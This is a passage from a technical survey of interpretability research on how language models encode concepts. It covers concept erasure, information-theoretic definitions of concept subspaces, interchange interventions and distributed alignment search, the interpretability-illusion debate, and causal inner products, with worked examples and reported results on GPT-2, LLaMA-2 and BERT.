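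Erasing gender from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the help of profession labels, only slightly reduced the accuracy of profession predictions. The loss was larger for BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss comes from how a particular model entangles the two properties, and not necessarily from a link between gender and profession in the world.

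An erased activation is useful for studying later layers only if those layers can still process it. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may not have the same number of dimensions as h, in which case g can't take it as input. The MANCE method is an add-on that restricts other erasers' edits to the region that natural activations occupy, which reduced side effects in a wide range of settings.

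*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) replaces the sum of two parts with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns h into a code that is independent of C, and the decoder rebuilds h from the code and the value of C. If the independence and the reconstruction are both exact, no readout can recover C from the code. Giving the decoder a different value of C produces a steered activation. The code serves as the remainder, and the concept component is reduced to a label, the value of C.

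### How much information has to go

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information about h can survive when r(h) contains none about C. Measured in bits, the limit is

I(r(h); h) ≤ H(h | C)

The left side is the information the erased activation carries about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty about h that remains once C is known. The result assumes that the set of possible activations is finite and that no activation occurs with more than one value of C.

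Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for French texts and two for English ones. Identifying one of the four takes two bits, and knowing the language supplies one, so at most one bit can remain after the language is erased. An erasure function reaches this limit if it maps one French and one English activation to one output and the other two to another. In general, the paper's construction reaches the limit if the activations in each class have the same list of probabilities, in any order. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but the construction loses more information than the limit requires.

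The pairing is arbitrary, though. If all activations are equally likely, pairing a French text about the weather with an English text about football preserves as many bits as pairing it with an English text about the weather. So reaching the limit doesn't guarantee that the later layers could use the result.

In experiments on synthetic data, INLP and LEACE kept a large share of the information about h but leaked much of the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods erased the concept well but lost most of the other information. The new construction reached the limit when the classes had matching probabilities. For real embeddings, it has to estimate those probabilities from samples. When used to erase gender from GloVe vectors, it leaked less gender information than any other method tested, and the original vectors were about as recoverable as with the earlier nonlinear methods.

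## Definition by where the information lies

Under the definition by information, a subspace encodes a concept C if the component of h inside it holds all the information that h has about C and the remainder holds none. A one-dimensional subspace is the line along a direction u. The definition by removal puts a condition only on the remainder.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, by Clément Guerner and four colleagues, precisely defines where the information about a concept lies. It measures information with the language model's own word probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how well someone trained a probe.

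### From "much" to "all"

The idea comes from work on word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the analogy in their title in 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender subspace, and split word vectors into a component in that subspace and a remainder.

The split let them estimate how much of an association between words is due to gender. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that difference to gender. For "pitcher" the figure was −1%. To reduce bias, they removed the gender component from neutral words such as "nurse" but not from words such as "queen".

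Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional subspace "captures much of the gender bias". Later papers state stronger versions of this claim. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a hypothesis that a linear subspace "(fully) contains" the gender bias information. Guerner and colleagues extend this to any concept as the linear subspace hypothesis, under which a linear subspace contains all of the information about the concept.

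In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested the assumption of linearity by building a nonlinear version of the 2016 method. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well. Determining whether it captures all of the bias requires a measure of information.

### Counting bits with the model's own predictions

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

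I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h)

Here H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing h, and H(C | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, if half of all verbs are plural and h always determines whether the verb is plural, then I(C; h) is one bit.

To calculate this, we need the probability of each concept value given h. Guerner and colleagues get it by adding up the model's probabilities for the words with that value:

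P(C = plural | h) = Σ P(y | h), summing over all plural verbs y

Here C is a property of the next word, as it was for Park and colleagues. Guerner and colleagues add to the model only a rule for classifying words as singular or plural.

The measure also needs typical activations, which in principle come from text the model generates. But this text was so unnatural that the right verb form was often unclear, so the experiments also used natural text and text generated with the model's least likely words excluded.

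### Walk and goes

Guerner and colleagues show why calculating the information in each part of h separately fails. Their example is a small language that has the plural "walk" and the singular "goes" but not "walks" or "go".

Suppose "walk" makes up 70% of the verbs and "goes" the other 30%. The uncertainty about number is then

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

Knowing the stem removes all of it, because the stem "walk" is always plural and the stem "go" is always singular.

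Suppose a network encodes the two properties in separate coordinates, h = (n, s), where n is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and s is +1 for "walk" and −1 for "go". The direction for number is (1, 0). But the remainder contains the stem, which carries 0.88 bits of information about number, so this direction fails the obvious test. Deleting the stem as well would pass the test, but the network could then not choose between the verbs. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in probes.

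The repair is to break the correlation. Take the concept component h_C from one random context and the remainder h_R from another, add them, and let the model predict a word from the sum. The distribution of these artificial activations is

q(h_C, h_R) = p(h_C) p(h_R)

and the prediction from a remainder alone is an average over all the concept components it might have met:

P_q(y | h_R) = Σ p(h_C) P(y | h_C + h_R)

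In the example, re-pairing has this effect:

| Number n | Stem s | Share in the text | Share after re-pairing | Predicted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70% | 49% | walk |
| +1 | −1 | 0% | 21% | go |
| −1 | +1 | 0% | 21% | walks |
| −1 | −1 | 30% | 9% | goes |

Each stem is now plural 70% of the time, so the stem holds no information about number. The first coordinate still holds 0.88 bits.

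This works because the imagined network gives sensible answers for two combinations that never occur in the text. Guerner and colleagues call the distribution counterfactual for this reason. A real network may not give sensible answers for such activations.

### The four conditions

Guerner and colleagues define four properties of a split, all measured on re-paired activations, as the subscript q indicates. Here ε is a small tolerance, and I(y; h | C) is the information that h adds about the next word y once C is known.

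- Erasure: I_q(C; h_R) < ε. The remainder alone holds almost no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: I_q(C; h) − I_q(C; h_C) < ε. The concept component alone holds almost everything that h does about the concept.
- Containment: I_q(y; h_C | C) < ε. For someone who already knows the concept's value, the concept component is almost no help in predicting the word.
- Stability: I_q(y; h | C) − I_q(y; h_R | C) < ε. For the same person, the remainder is almost as useful as the whole activation.

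Erasure and encapsulation aren't enough on their own. If the concept component were all of h, the remainder would be zero and both conditions would hold for any concept. Containment and stability rule this out, because h also contains everything else the model uses to choose a word.

In the walk and goes example, the direction (1, 0) meets all four conditions exactly. Given the number, the first coordinate is constant, so it adds nothing, and the stem provides all the remaining information about which word comes next.

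### A causal graph

Guerner and colleagues also give a causal reason for drawing the two parts independently. They imagine that the model chooses a value for C before it chooses a word:

- context → C → h_C → next word
- context → h_R → next word

The context influences C without fully determining it. In ordinary text, h_C and h_R are correlated because both depend on the context.

Now suppose someone sets C to a value c by hand, an operation written do(C = c). This cuts the arrow from the context to C. The concept component then depends only on c and the remainder only on the context, so the two are independent. The next word has the probability

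P(y | h_R, do(C = c)) = Σ P(y | h_R + g_C) p(g | c)

where g runs over activations from contexts with the value c, and g_C is the concept component of g. In practice, this means swapping in concept components from other contexts with the desired value and averaging the predictions.

If the graph is correct, all four conditions provably hold exactly. The converse doesn't follow, so finding a subspace that meets the conditions doesn't prove that the graph is correct.

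The graph also depends on two assumptions that real networks don't satisfy. The proof for containment requires C to determine h_C, so every plural context would need the same concept component. C must also have an effect on h beyond that of the context, but in an ordinary language model the context determines h completely. Guerner and colleagues call this second assumption "a minor departure from reality". The experiments therefore test how useful the approximation is.

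### Tests on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

The experiments covered English verb number, French grammatical gender and four kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews, and used LEACE to find one direction per concept. The models were a large English GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and a smaller French GPT-2. The sentiment experiments added a phrase such as "The food was" to the end of each review and compared the probabilities of positive adjectives ("delicious") with those of negative ones ("bland").

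To make the results comparable, they turned each condition into a ratio. Erasure, for example, became

1 − I_q(C; h_R) / I(C; h)

and encapsulation became I_q(C; h_C) / I(C; h). The ideal value is 1 for all four ratios. The column "both parts" adds the share of concept information in the component to the share in the remainder. These are the results for ten of the eleven combinations of concept and model:

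| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Both parts | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Number | LLaMA-2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French gender | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ambiance | GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Ambiance | LLaMA-2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
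| Food | GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Food | LLaMA-2 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Noise | GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Noise | LLaMA-2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Service | GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Across all eleven, the means were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. On average, then, a direction held about half of the concept information, and the remainder still held about a third. These results don't support the claim that one direction contains all of the concept information, at least for the directions that LEACE found. Guerner and colleagues couldn't tell whether LEACE had picked up spurious correlations or whether the models encode the concepts nonlinearly.

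Re-pairing made a large difference for some concepts. For food on GPT-2, the erasure ratio was 0.74 with re-pairing and 0.27 without it, which suggests that much of the information left in the remainder came from other features that correlate with the concept. For ambiance on GPT-2, the ratio was lower with re-pairing (0.84) than without it (0.97).

The next test was whether the direction could control the model's choice of word. After "The kids", the model should prefer "walk" to "walks". The intervention succeeds if setting the concept to singular makes the model prefer "walks". For English number, the intervention produced the requested form almost as often as the unmodified models had chosen the correct one, even though the direction held only about half of the information.

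Success only requires one of two words to overtake the other, so the remainder can still favour the original form as long as the new concept component outweighs it.

The intervention failed for French gender. It scored lower than erasing the concept, which had itself barely reduced the model's accuracy. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model, which was smaller and had less training data, and report that smaller English GPT-2 models also did worse on grammatical number. They didn't test a stronger French model, so French gender itself could be part of the problem.

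They also compared their intervention with human rewrites of the reviews. Each review had several rewritten versions, each differing from the original in one aspect, such as the food. A good method should predict how such a rewrite changes a classifier's rating of the review.

The intervention was competitive with existing methods on BERT but nearly useless on GPT-2. On BERT, with a five-star scale, it reduced LEACE's error in the direction of the predicted change from 0.77 to 0.58, where 0 is perfect. The best result in the benchmark's own paper was 0.63. On GPT-2, the error stayed at about 0.99, compared with 0.59 for the best existing method.

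### Does the information add up?

It is tempting to read the split as an accounting of information, with some in the concept component and the rest in the remainder. Guerner and colleagues prove that

I_q(C; h) = I_q(C; h_C) + I_q(C; h_R)

in the limit where erasure and encapsulation are perfect. But in that limit the first term on the right is the whole amount and the second is zero, so the equation is true almost by definition. In general, the two parts satisfy

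I(C; h) = I(C; h_C) + I(C; h_R) + I(h_C; h_R | C) − I(h_C; h_R)

The last term is the information that the parts hold about each other. It explains why, in the *walk* and *goes* example before re-pairing, number and stem each hold 0.88 bits about C but also hold 0.88 bits together, so their sum is twice the total.

Re-pairing makes the parts independent, so the last term becomes zero. The sum then cannot exceed the total, but it can be smaller because the third term remains.

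The clearest case is a concept that is the exclusive-or of two signs. Let h = (s₁, s₂), where the entries are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let C be whether the signs differ. Either sign alone gives no information about C, but both together give one bit. If the concept component is the first coordinate and the remainder is the second, erasure is therefore perfect but encapsulation fails completely.

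This can happen in real networks. In the Othello network, a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. Even the last layer can compute an exclusive-or if each concept value has more than one word. For example, "differ" could have two words with vectors (k, −k) and (−k, k), and "same" two words with (k, k) and (−k, −k). If k is large, the model almost always outputs a word with the right value.

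The answer also changes if we rotate the split. Along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the coordinate of h is 0 when the signs differ and about ±1.41 when they are the same, so the component reveals C. The remainder reveals it too, because it is zero only when the signs are the same. For the model with four words and a large k, the information in bits is:

| Split | Activations | Component | Remainder | Whole |
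|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along an axis | natural or re-paired | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Along a diagonal | natural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Along a diagonal | re-paired | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The last row is low because half of the re-paired activations are new points such as (2, 0) and (0, 0), where the model gives "same" and "differ" equal probability. The counterfactual measure therefore depends partly on how the model responds to activations it never produces.

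The experimental results deviate in both directions. For ambiance on GPT-2, the two parts together account for only 25% of the concept information. This could mean that the model reads ambiance from a combination of the two, or that re-pairing disrupted its predictions.

For three of the LLaMA-2 results, the parts add up to more than 100%. The sum can't exceed the total information under re-pairing, but the ratios divide by the information in natural activations, which can be smaller than that total. Estimation error could also contribute.

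*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) separates redundancy, which is information available from either source alone, from synergy, which is available only from both together. The walk and goes language has 0.88 bits of redundancy, and the exclusive-or has one bit of synergy. Subtracting the information in each source from the information in both together gives synergy minus redundancy, so the result can be zero even when both are present.

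### Later attempts

Guerner and colleagues evaluated their definition at the final representation, where g is just the softmax formula. They did not search for the direction that scores best on their measure, because calculating it involves nested sums over every possible activation, which made optimising it impractical. They left an approximation to future work. A better direction could therefore hold much more than half of the information. Later papers kept the idea of checking both parts but measured them differently.

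Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, returned to probes, which also work on speech models. They train two probes on each part, one for the concept and one for a single other concept. The four scores correspond roughly to the four conditions above, although Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" for the pair that corresponds to erasure and encapsulation.

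In BERT's activations for short biographies, logistic regression and LEACE found two different directions for gender. A probe could read gender from either direction as accurately as from the full activation, so two different directions can each hold all the linearly readable information about a concept. Removing the LEACE direction prevented a probe from reading gender from the rest of the activation, but removing the logistic regression direction did not.

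LEACE did worse on new data. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace on one set of recordings and tested it on another, LEACE left substantial information about both speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT, a speech model. Speaker identity was especially hard to remove. A 40-dimensional subspace fitted to 40 speakers transferred poorly to 40 new ones, and using 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Adding dimensions captured more information about speakers but also more about speech sounds.

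In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues found a similar tension in interventions. Methods that change the target property more completely also tend to affect other properties more.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a two-sided intervention test instead of measuring information. It estimates a subspace at layer 30 of a language model from 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. If the subspace contains the information required for the predictions, restoring the activation's component inside it should repair most corrupted predictions, while restoring the remainder should have little effect.

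The approach of Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, keeps the information conditions and gives up the subspace. It looks for a map r with

I(r(h); C) = 0 and H(h | r(h), C) = 0

The first condition is the full independence that nonlinear erasers are designed to achieve. The second means that r(h) and the concept's value together determine h exactly, so nothing else is lost. The method also needs a classifier that predicts C from h, and the classifier's mistakes limit how complete the erasure can be.

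Infinitely many maps satisfy both conditions, because the pairing of activations is as arbitrary as in the earlier example of French and English texts. Saillenfest narrows the choice by requiring an activation and its counterpart with a different concept value to have the same r(h). The map is also built so that the step between counterparts lies mostly along the difference between the class averages. The direction therefore comes from the assumption of constant differences, since the information conditions don't determine one here.

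## Definition by what changes when the component is swapped

A layer can hold information about a concept that the later layers never use. The definition by swapping therefore looks at the output. A direction u encodes a concept C for the network if replacing an activation's coordinate along u with the coordinate from another input changes the output as changing C would. Call the input whose run we alter the base, and the input that supplies the new coordinate the source. If their activations are h_b and h_s, the altered activation is

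h′ = h_b + (u · h_s − u · h_b) u

and the later layers compute g(h′). If the base has a singular subject and the source a plural one, the network should now prefer "are" to "is". If both subjects are singular, the swap should make no difference.

### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that papers on linear representations often conflate. The formation claim is that the computation from the input to h makes the concept linearly readable, and the use claim is that later layers rely on the concept to produce the output. A successful probe supports only the formation claim.

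Once the model, layer, feature and data are fixed, the feature also needs a list of possible values, a loss for wrong predictions and a tolerance ε. The two claims then become:

- Formation: the feature meets the definition by readout, with an expected loss of at most ε.
- Use: given such a readout, a specified intervention on h changes the model's output in the way that changing the feature would.

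The second definition does not specify the intervention, so a claim about use must also state the change made to h. For example, one could swap a coordinate or, as Park and colleagues did, add a steering vector at the last layer.

A third intervention is to remove the component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to delete linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. For example, they tested whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict a word. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

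A drop in accuracy after removal shows only that something in the deleted subspace mattered. Kumar and colleagues found that repeated probing can delete correlated features along with the concept. Removal also can't show whether the model uses a property correctly.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the value of a concept instead of deleting it. They had BERT fill in the blank in sentences such as "The skater the officers love … happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause, so it should agree with "skater". A model that treated the blank as inside the clause would make the verb agree with "officers" and predict "are".

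They started from their split of h into a remainder h_N and components along eight probe directions w₁, …, w₈. The two edits amount to

inside: h_N + α Σ |w_i · h| w_i

outside: h_N − α Σ |w_i · h| w_i

The absolute values put the activation on the same side of all eight probes, whichever side it started on. With α = 1, the edit would keep each coordinate's size and flip its sign where necessary. The main experiments used α = 4, so the new concept component was four times as long as the original. Other values of α gave similar trends.

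The effect on the verb would mean little if the eight directions also encoded grammatical number. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probes only on sentences with past-tense verbs, most of which have the same form in the singular and the plural. They also used the same words inside and outside relative clauses, such as "book" in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

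Before any edit, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". The "inside" edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, but the probability had little room to fall. Among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 16 points.

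The controls also came out as expected. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Edits in ten random eight-dimensional subspaces caused only small changes, which didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

Probes could read the concept accurately at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle ones. The model seems to form the concept in the other layers without using it there. Ravfogel and colleagues are more cautious about negative results, because later nonlinear layers may transform an edited activation in ways that a linear method can't capture.

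### Searching for the component to swap

Probes chose those eight directions, and the later layers had no say in the choice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, instead search for the component that does best when swapped. They start with a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network carries out, including its intermediate variables. They then test it with interchange interventions:

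1. Run the network on the source input and save the component that supposedly holds the variable.
2. Run the network on the base input, but replace that component with the saved one.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base input if the variable had its value from the source.
4. Check whether the network gives the same answer.

The share of base and source pairs for which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

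A small network from the paper shows why the direction matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives h_b = (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives h_s = (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output from "false" to "true".

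- Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still "false".
- Swapping along u = (0.94, 0.34) replaces a coordinate of 0 with a coordinate of 1 and gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true".

The network has a direction for its first input, but no neuron for it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It can also swap several coordinates at once, which Lee and colleagues write as

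h′ = Rᵀ [(I − Π) R h_b + Π R h_s]

R first rotates both activations. Π then keeps the first k rotated coordinates of the source, and I − Π keeps the remaining rotated coordinates of the base. Adding the two gives all d coordinates, which Rᵀ rotates back. If k = 1 and u is the first row of R, this is the formula for swapping along u.

Training adjusts only R, not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. The researcher chooses the layer and k in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, tested on the language model Alpaca, that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

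### Equality and entailment

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs, as in (A, A, B, B), or within neither, as in (A, B, C, D). It is "false" if they match within only one pair, as in (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results.

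In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 0.88 with one rotated coordinate for each pair, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, where chance is about 0.50. By the third layer, DAS was at chance too. These accuracies are for the input pairs DAS trained on, so they don't show how well the rotations generalise.

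Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the component for the left-hand pair to look for the identity of the first object. It scored 0.51, so the component seems to hold information about whether the objects match rather than which objects they are.

The second experiment had a different outcome. A version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the entailment. DAS found a component for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second, each using 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates at layer 9, with an accuracy of 1.00.

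But this time, a second rotation could divide the entailment component into separate parts for the two words, with an accuracy of 0.98. BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" there rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so a perfect score couldn't show which of the two the component stored. This problem arises for any component that contains enough information to determine the concept.

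Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. It couldn't beat chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A search through enough random structure can therefore find something that partly passes the test, even though training never put the concept there.

### A direction that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed in a trained network by creating a pathway that is normally inactive. Let x be +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Suppose that one part of a network holds h = (x, 0), while a connection around this part carries x directly to the output. The output is

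y = x + 2 h₂

where h₂ is the second coordinate of h, and a positive y means a plural verb. The later layers ignore the first coordinate. They would respond to the second, but it is always 0. In a normal run, then, h has no influence on the verb.

Now swap along u = (0.71, 0.71), with a plural base (1, 0) and a singular source (−1, 0). Their coordinates along u are 0.71 and −0.71, so

h′ = (1, 0) − 1.41 u = (0, −1)

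y = 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

The network switches to the singular verb, as the definition requires. The first coordinate supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second passes it on. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, and neither does replacing all of h with (−1, 0).

This direction even satisfies both parts of Lee and colleagues' definition. The number can be recovered exactly from the readout u · h, which equals 0.71x, and swapping the component changes the output correctly.

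Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences of the form "Ann and Bob came in, and Bob handed the map to", which the model should continue with "Ann". It does this by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this position inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP multiplies its 3,072 internal numbers by a matrix that outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 of the internal dimensions have no effect on later computation.

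Each swap was scored by the percentage of the model's log-odds in favour of the correct name that it removed. At 100%, the two names are tied on average.

| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so "ignored" in the residual stream means ignored only by the three attention heads that do most of the name copying.

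In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part that later layers ignore, and swapping the whole activation slightly helped the model answer correctly. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones. All three swaps worked in the residual stream, which they consider safer because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to go through it.

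### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry.

They argue that deleting the part of a direction that the output ignores can also make a good direction fail. In the grammatical number example, if we treat the x that bypasses h as a third coordinate, the full activation is (x, 0, x). The direction (0, 0, 1) carries the number to the output. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swapping formula preserves only 20% of the effect.

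However, that figure depends on the vector's length, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to one. The swap then produces (1, −0.8, 0.6), and y = −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect, because its remaining part lies on the same line. So in this network, the test doesn't reject the good direction but can't distinguish it from the bad one.

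Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, where rotating the three coordinates can swap the two directions. The distinction matters in GPT-2 because the MLP and the route around it are separate components.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP swap changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model was right 91.6% of the time. They would interpret such a low score as a failure to find anything. A 50% reduction in log-odds needn't change any answers, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a task, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer.

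The teams agree on the residual stream, where swaps along a single direction changed the preferred name about 75% of the time in one paper and 70% in the other. A minimum score would therefore rule out the MLP direction in GPT-2, but not the direction in the small example, where the swap always works. Replacing all of h reveals the problem with both directions.

The researchers also disagree about a test of factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions that could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again disappeared when the ignored part was removed. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to reproduce the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

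### Why the map has to be linear

The swapping test doesn't strictly require a rotation. Any invertible map φ could take its place:

h′ = φ⁻¹ [(I − Π) φ(h_b) + Π φ(h_s)]

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on φ, the test is almost empty. For any algorithm that solves a task, some φ gives a perfect score on any network that meets these conditions:

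- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, φ can work as a lookup table. It gives each input a code in which the part to be swapped and the remainder each identify the input. After the swap, the swapped part identifies the source input and the remainder identifies the base input. Together they determine the algorithm's answer, so φ⁻¹ can send each mixed code to an activation that produces that answer, even if the network never computed the variable.

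The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained useful ones. On the task with two pairs of objects, invertible neural networks scored over 80% on an untrained network. On a task with names like the one for GPT-2, they scored close to 100% on untrained language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn this task even when fully trained.

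Rotations gave more sensible results. On the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own, which suggests that they detect something the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn some of the task themselves.

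The nonlinear maps scored poorly when the names in the test set were absent from the training set. They had generalised to new examples that used names from the training set, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed the problem.

Restricting the search to directions makes it less likely to find an encoding that the network doesn't use, but it also assumes that networks encode concepts linearly. If no rotation passes the test, the concept may be absent or the network may encode it nonlinearly. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known example of a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable.

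Linear maps can also produce false matches. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, whereas a general invertible linear map can read along b and write along a, like the oblique removal of "cat". This is useful for concepts whose encoding and decoding directions differ, but it also makes it easier to read one feature and change another. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports this problem on a grammatical task, where the learned map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations had failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps, but the extra flexibility made spurious pathways more likely. The paper still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail, provided that researchers check whether each pathway links unrelated features.

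## Which directions can be compared, and what "orthogonal" means

Distributed alignment search swaps the coordinate along a chosen direction and leaves everything perpendicular to that direction as it was for the base input. Most of the other splits also rely on right angles. Which vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, and researchers disagree about whether a trained model has a correct one.

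### Same predictions, different angles

At the last layer, the model's predictions depend on h only through the scores h · γ(y). Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every word vector γ(y) with A γ(y) and every activation h with A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The scores stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀ h) · (A γ(y)) = h · γ(y)

Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the model's probabilities, so it has the same value for all versions that give the same probabilities.

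In the earlier example, the word direction for gender was (0.6, 0.8), the one for capitalisation was (1, 0), and h was (2, 1). Let A have the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1):

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction, "king" to "queen" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Capitalisation direction, "king" to "King" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Angle between them | 53° | 90° |
| Activation h | (2, 1) | (2, 2.5) |
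| Log-odds of "queen" over "king" | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds of "King" over "king" | 2 | 2 |
| h after projecting out gender | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, 0) |
| Log-odds of "King" over "king" after that | 0.8 | 2 |

Other choices of A could produce any angle between 0° and 180°. In the last row, both projections make "queen" and "king" equally likely, but only one changes the odds of a capital letter. The two columns describe the same predictions, so the predictions alone don't determine the orthogonal component.

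Parallel differences stay parallel for every choice of A, so the definition by constant differences and its theorems on measurement and intervention don't need an inner product. The result of Garg and colleagues that short vectors force near-right angles does need one, because lengths and angles both change with A.

### An inner product chosen by meaning

A general inner product of two word directions b and b′ is b · M b′, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one for which

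b_C · M b_Z = 0

whenever the concepts C and Z are causally separable, as gender and capitalisation are. Separable concepts are therefore perpendicular by definition.

In the example, M = AᵀA works. Multiplying the gender direction by M gives (0, 0.8), which points along (0, 1), the encoding direction for gender in the earlier example.

An encoding direction for C must have a positive dot product with b_C and a dot product of zero with every separable b_Z. The vector M b_C meets both conditions, and its direction is the only one that does if C has d − 1 separable concepts whose directions, together with b_C, span the whole space. A causal inner product therefore converts each decoding direction into the matching encoding direction. The two directions coincide in coordinates where the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product.

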